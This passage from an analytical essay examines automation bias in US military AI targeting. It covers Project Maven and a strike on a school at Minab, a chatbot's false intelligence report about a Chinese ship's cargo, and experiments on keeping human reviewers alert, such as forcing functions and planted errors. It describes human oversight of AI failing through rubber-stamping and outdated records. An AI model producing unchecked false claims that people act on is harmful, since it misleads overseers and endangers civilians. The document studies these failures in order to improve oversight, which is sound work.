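The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

That cut could matter because one person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, while ten people could finish in about two working days. Ten minutes might have been enough to find a school that was on Google Maps, but a team of ten could also have missed it, or found it and failed to get the record changed, as the analyst did in 2019.

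Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, traced the staff shortage to two decades of counterterrorism, during which he said targeting had become a dying career field. He said he could barely find people to do the work in 2017. Software therefore cannot be the only reason that so few people examined each target. Shanahan also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

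After the strike, the people still choosing targets may have learned little from it. The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Analysts would normally then have reviewed all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what had happened. Three sources told CNN that nobody had ordered this review by early July (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned in interviews. A US official disputed part of this and said the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review. Either way, other targeting staff had no detailed findings to learn from for months. People in the laboratory did check more carefully after seeing an aid fail, but they had seen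 exactly how it failed.

### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

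Most of these changes add a machine check. A check could still make a reviewer better informed, depending on what it shows her. If Maven displays the 2013 image beside the 2018 one, she can see the soccer pitch and draw her own conclusion. If it only puts a colored mark beside the entry, she learns only that the software has found something. If no mark appears, she has more reason than before to assume that nothing is wrong, which users reportedly assumed even when Maven had no such check. That assumption would now usually be right, which makes it harder to abandon when it is wrong. Bainbridge's question about alarms also applies, since somebody still has to notice when the check stops working.

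Maven's new check has reportedly caught anomalies, which is encouraging, but its reliability also depends on how many it missed. If Maven flagged 30 bad records in a list of 1,000, it could have missed one other or 70 others. A command can estimate how many it missed only by having people examine a sample of the records that Maven did not flag.

More flags would also have made little difference to commanders who bypassed the earlier ones. The tighter procedures are more promising on this point because they could require somebody to look at a recent image before a strike. How much they help depends on whether that person has time to look and whether commanders in a hurry can waive the step.

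Maven still cannot correct the military's main database by itself. If a reviewer drops a site because of a flag but nobody corrects its entry there, another command may later receive the same wrong description. Something similar happened to the 2019 note. Some defense officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

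At Minab, people had entered an outdated fact and software passed it on. In another case from the same war, the software appears to have produced the false claim itself. Everything known about the second case comes from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). US forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials determined that the chatbot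 had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report had "almost started a war" and called it "entirely false".

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air when the officials found the error. He notes that CNN's report does not explain how they found it. They must have traced the claim to the chatbot at some point, since they knew where the mistake had come from. Perhaps a skeptical reader asked to see the manifest, in which case ordinary review worked, although very late. Or another agency may have had better information about the cargo from unrelated intelligence, in which case the military was lucky that it arrived in time.

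Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible if the analyst understood shipping documents and still accepted the chatbot's wrong reading of one. But an analyst who couldn't interpret the document would have had no independent basis for doubting the chatbot, and may have asked it for that reason. The officers who received the finished report were further removed from the document and may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

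Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where a claim came from. The shared driver in the warehouse folder illustrates this problem.

People can still stop an operation based on a false AI-assisted report, as they did here. Nobody outside the military knows how many such reports have circulated or how many went unchallenged, so it is unclear how often people stop these operations. The planned operation was also slower than a missile strike, which allowed a chance to discover the error that nobody had with the Tomahawks at Minab. Preparing to board a ship takes time, and a boarding party would have seen the cargo, though the two countries' forces might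 already have clashed by then.

According to Keating's summary of a report in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Checking so little would be complacency in the strict sense if the reviewers assumed the system was more reliable than it was. If their commanders knew the error rate and decided to accept it, the reviewers' awareness was not the main problem, and informing them better would have changed little.

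### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Staff also relied on wrong records long before Maven. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and poor methods, and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and they ordered the strike.

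George Tenet, then the CIA's director, gave the official explanation in this case, telling a congressional committee that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's "work force has been spread thin". After the Minab strike 27 years later, unnamed officials described overstretched staff and outdated records to journalists.

The Belgrade embassy bombing weakens the case against Maven in one respect, because it happened without AI. A wrong record, thinly spread staff and planners who trusted another agency's work were enough to cause a disaster. The planners were reviewing a finished product, much like an analyst who opens a folder built by an agent. They trusted that the CIA had done the checking, much as some users reportedly trusted that Maven had.

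Analysts who build a target package themselves can also make mistakes. The CIA's staff identified the building themselves and still got it wrong. Someone who uses a poor method to place an address on a map can work through every step attentively and end up at the wrong building. At Minab, by contrast, the original description was probably correct when it was written, and the building's use changed afterward. An analyst who rebuilt the package from current images would very likely have seen the playground.

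The mistake in Belgrade happened without automation, but Maven may still have made such mistakes more common in 2026. Comparing the two air campaigns would require knowing how many old records each used and how many its staff caught, and no such count is public. The number of targets also matters, because the same error rate leads to more wrong strikes when a command attacks more targets.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

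In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars analysis from November 2026, Shabibi (2026) tried to look beyond single cases by examining civilian harm in Somalia. The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and that he found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

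The second finding is the stronger one. Advocates often say AI targeting makes strikes more precise, and if it had greatly reduced civilian deaths in Somalia, the record should show some sign of it. The increase is much harder to attribute to Maven because information about which US strikes used the software remains classified, so Shabibi could not compare those strikes with the others.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump signed a directive that loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Until then, US forces could generally target suspected members of the militant group al-Shabaab only if they judged them to be a threat to the United States. The directive let them kill anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand, as The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains. The looser rules could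 have led to more civilian deaths even if analysts had understood every target perfectly.

The number of strikes also grew by about a third, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, total deaths would also have risen by about a third, with no loss of care or awareness. Faster software, the new rules, or both may have made the additional strikes possible.

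Civilian death counts are in dispute. In 2020 Airwars estimated that US operations had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two (The Intercept, *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, 2020). Africa Command said that al-Shabaab had used doctored footage and coerced people into making false claims. The official figure is almost certainly too low, but Airwars' range is so wide that a moderate change from one year to the next could go unnoticed.

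Shabibi's analysis includes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

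Maven gave the commander the first level of situation awareness by alerting him to a vehicle he might otherwise never have noticed. It evidently did not help him understand who was inside. Without Maven, Barakat would probably have got home, but if the men had been Islamic State fighters, the same detection might have saved American soldiers.

A better comparison would match strikes planned with Maven to similar strikes planned without it, under the same rules and in the same months. The military could make this comparison from its own files, but it would measure harm, not awareness. Staff who know that civilians are present may decide to strike anyway, and a reviewer who never opened the sources may approve a target that matches its description in the folder.

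## Trials of measures to keep reviewers aware

Most of the changes to Maven after the Minab strike added automated checks. Researchers have also tested ways to improve people's own checking, mostly in simulators and online experiments. None of these trials used target packages, so applying their results to targeting is an inference, even when the participants were military pilots.

### Going back to manual work for a while

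Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly doing a task by hand makes people better at monitoring its automation afterward. Participants flew a simulation for three half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation handled the engine task. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

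For the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken the task back caught significantly more. They had probably got used to looking at the engine display again, which fits the explanation that complacent people have moved their attention elsewhere. They are unlikely to have recovered a lost skill, because 40 minutes is too short a time to lose one. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

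Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 experiments in which tasks moved back and forth between people and automation. These handoffs improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with fixed automation or manual work. They improved a mixed group of safety measures, including situation awareness and recovery from failures, by about 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Many of the systems aimed to relieve overloaded people, which is different from keeping them alert. None of the experiments measured long-term skill retention, but two had people do the task by hand afterward, and one of those found a slight decline.

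Who decides when a task switches between a person and automation may also matter. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once in a simulator. The pilots understood the situation better when they chose whether to hand a task to the automation than when the system took it over by itself. An analyst who decides which packages to give to agents might likewise keep better track of her work than one whose software decides for her.

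In targeting, the equivalent would be for reviewers to build some of the packages by hand. This should reduce complacency and, over years, loss of skill. It would help less with any particular package. The participants in 1996 went back to monitoring the same engines, but an analyst who has just built a package on a radar site has learned nothing about the warehouse she reviews next. She might still carry over the habit of asking where an informant got his information.

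### Letting people see the machine fail

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin twice tested whether trainees check an automated aid more carefully if they have seen it fail. Each experiment had 24 participants, who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. In the first, trainees who had experienced rare failures of the aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. The researchers cautioned that such training might not eliminate complacency.

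Experiencing one kind of automation failure can make people more careful about that kind only. In the second experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) let some trainees experience an alarm system that failed to report faults, and only told the others that failures might occur. The trainees who had experienced the failures later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults that it had not reported. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong ones just as often.

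If reviewers behave the same way, an analyst who discovers that agents left out the ice factory may start looking for other omissions but still believe every statement the agents wrote. To learn to check for both omissions and false statements, she would need to see examples of each.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But in the later space-capsule experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early on were less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis afterwards, so experience can apparently make the error rarer without preventing it. Instructions do seem to have little effect. In an experiment on uninhabited vehicles, participants were sent messages telling them to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was out of line with the aid's reliability, but the messages did not improve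 their accuracy.

A command could give its reviewers this experience by planting known errors. Somebody outside the review team would copy a finished package, change it and put it in the queue. In the warehouse folder, he might remove the four-month-old image and leave only the older one with the trucks. After deciding on the package, the analyst would learn that it was a test and what was wrong with it. Reviewers seldom get such feedback otherwise. Planted errors would also make faults more common, which should help if reviewers miss them because their vigilance has declined.

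A planted error that reached the main database could mislead another command years later, as the outdated entry on Minab did. The altered copy should therefore exist only in the review queue, and the software should prevent anyone from sending it on to vetting. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors, for instance if the person who plants them always tampers with the images.

### Refresher practice

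Seeing a machine fail will not help an analyst who no longer knows how to do the work herself. *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) compared four kinds of refresher in two studies, each with 68 participants who had learned to start up a simulated plant.

| Refresher | What it preserved | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Practicing the start-up again | Skill | Takes time on the simulator |
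| Demonstrating the start-up as a test | Skill | Higher mental workload |
| Rehearsing the steps mentally | Knowledge | Skill declined moderately |
| Taking a test on the procedure | Knowledge | Skill declined moderately |

People could remember a procedure and still get worse at carrying it out. Similarly, a quiz on the targeting standards might remind an analyst that she must document her sources, but it would give her no practice in noticing when two reports come from the same source. To practice that, she would have to work through the reports on an old case whose answer her instructor knows.

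Such exercises can be short. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarizing a review by its psychologists, reported that even minor refreshers have an effect, and that feedback during the original training helps people retain complex skills. The evidence is better for procedures with known steps, such as starting up a plant, than for judgment. Nobody can give an analyst a complete list of what else an apparent warehouse might be.

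### What airlines have done about manual flying

Airlines have tried to maintain pilots' manual flying skills on a much larger scale. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were doing so. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

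The FAA (2017) issued another alert on manual flying. Its current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to fly an entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and leaves the captain to decide when conditions are suitable. It advises airlines to use data to check that their policies work, and to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The guidance is not binding, but a separate rule requires airlines to train pilots in certain manual maneuvers in simulators.

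It is unclear whether any of this has worked, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of pilots' skills, or of how often they fly by hand, before and after the guidance. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports the most recent figures, from a survey of just over 20 airlines worldwide. About 30 percent of the airlines admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents also said that pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared that flight-data monitoring would flag their deviations. The survey is too small to show whether skills are improving or declining, but it suggests that many airlines still don't know.

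A command that encouraged its analysts to build packages by hand would therefore be copying a sensible policy whose effect is unknown. It could avoid two of the airlines' problems fairly easily, by recording from the start how many packages each analyst builds by hand and by keeping the results out of performance reviews. A third problem is harder to avoid, because if analysts may build by hand only in quiet weeks, those weeks may never come, just as the permitted conditions never arrived for the pilots at that one airline. The FAA's advice on quotas also applies, since no study supports building any particular share of packages by hand.

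### Showing the reviewer more

Better displays are an attractive remedy because they take up little time, but trials of them have had mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that show what automation is doing. They ran three nuclear simulator experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays covered individual devices such as controllers and safety interlocks, and the crews performed better with them. In the third, automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays, and the crews got no such benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson warned against assuming that the transparency principle extends to agents.

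Experiments on military tasks have not settled whether displays that explain an agent's behavior improve operators' situation awareness. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed trials of a US military design framework for showing operators what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Performance sometimes improved, but the few trials that reported situation awareness showed little or no effect on it. The displays also differed so much between trials that the results are hard to combine. Vogl and colleagues tested Army aviators and found that displays explaining the automation's state and reasons increased workload and lowered comprehension.

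In other experiments, people accepted or rejected advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, which is closer to reviewing a package. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, they had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. A more informative display made them more accurate, but it did not offset the harm from having less time. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), a more informative display did not improve accuracy, and people verified the advice less. When the stakes were high, they verified more and rejected more of the wrong advice, which is mildly encouraging for targeting because its stakes are usually high.

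The effort of checking may explain part of this disagreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An analyst needs only a second to read a date printed beside an image, but reading a log of 300 searches could take her longer than reading the folder, so she will probably skip the log.

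A useful display for the warehouse might therefore show the age of each image, the original source of each informant's story and one line on each building that the agents rejected. This would restore some of the feedback that someone who builds the package gets. A fluent paragraph on why the agents chose the warehouse could instead persuade the analyst that she doesn't need to open the images.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

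Some designers delay the machine's answer or make people think before they can accept it, instead of giving them more to read. They call these designs cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates.

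Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Another group had no AI.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

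The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but people using these designs still did far worse than those who never saw the AI's suggestion. Some of those who answered before seeing the suggestion had presumably been right and then changed their minds. A command that asks reviewers for their own judgment first should therefore keep a record of it and send any disagreement with the agents to a third person.

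Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. Their overall scores were almost the same with both, so they must have done slightly worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts that loss at about five percentage points. If agents were wrong only 2 percent of the time, reviewers would then reject many more good packages than bad ones. That may still be reasonable for a command, because it can review a rejected package again but can't undo a strike.

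Forcing designs may help less with harder judgments. *AI Watchdog* also cites a trial in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they did particularly little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging the warehouse is more like assessing a patient than finding the potatoes on a plate, because it also requires weighing uncertain evidence.

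The most relevant test involving language-model output is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). The 214 participants worked on writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan of its steps and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

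The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking both kinds of question seemed no better and possibly worse, so a command should be wary of combining measures. Reviewers' preferences are evidently a poor guide to which measure works. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, and in the meal experiment the people who most liked using the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong.

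For the warehouse, the software could ask, "What has to be true for these two reports to count as separate evidence?" An analyst who tried to answer might find the driver. The question would have to change with each package. Otherwise, by the two hundredth, she could be typing the same answer without thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

All of these questions are about material the agents included. To find out what they left out, a second analyst would have to rebuild the package from the officer's original request without seeing the agents' version. She might then come across the ice factory. A command could do this for a random sample of packages and compare the two versions of each.

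### What the measures would cost

The earlier example of a command that receives 1,000 packages a month and has 300 hours to review them gives an idea of how much time these measures would take. Assume also that building a package by hand takes nine hours, reading the sources and reaching an independent view takes one hour, and planting an error takes one hour.

| Procedure | Cause it would address | Extra staff hours a month |
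|---|---|---|
| Build 20 packages by hand | Complacency, unused skills | 180 |
| Rebuild 20 random packages without seeing the agents' version | Passive reading, information the agents left out | 180, plus time to compare |
| Plant 20 known errors | Complacency, declining vigilance | 26 |
| Give ten analysts a half-day exercise every three months | Unused skills | 13 |
| Write down an independent view of every package first | Passive reading | 1,000 |
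| Spend three minutes on the assumptions behind every package | Passive reading | 50 |
| Show image dates, original sources and rejected buildings | Lost feedback | Almost none after the software work |

The team cannot ask for an independent view of every package at this pace, because it could review only about 230 packages that way in its 300 hours. It could reserve the step for buildings that civilians might use, but someone would first have to recognize those buildings, which was the difficulty with the warehouse.

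The same work can serve the first two procedures. If agents and analysts independently build the same 20 packages, the analysts get their practice and the command gets its comparison. The command would learn slowly, however, because if 2 percent of the agents' packages contain a serious error, a random 20 have a two-in-three chance of including none.

Planted errors produce results sooner because the command knows where they are. If reviewers catch six of the 20 errors planted in a month, the true share could plausibly be from 12 to 54 percent, but a year of the same monthly results would narrow the range to about 24 to 36 percent. The command could also use planted errors to test the other measures, for instance by giving only half of its reviewers the question about assumptions. It would need about 93 planted errors in each half to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 30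 to 50 percent, which would take a little over nine months at 20 a month. It would need somewhat more if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses.
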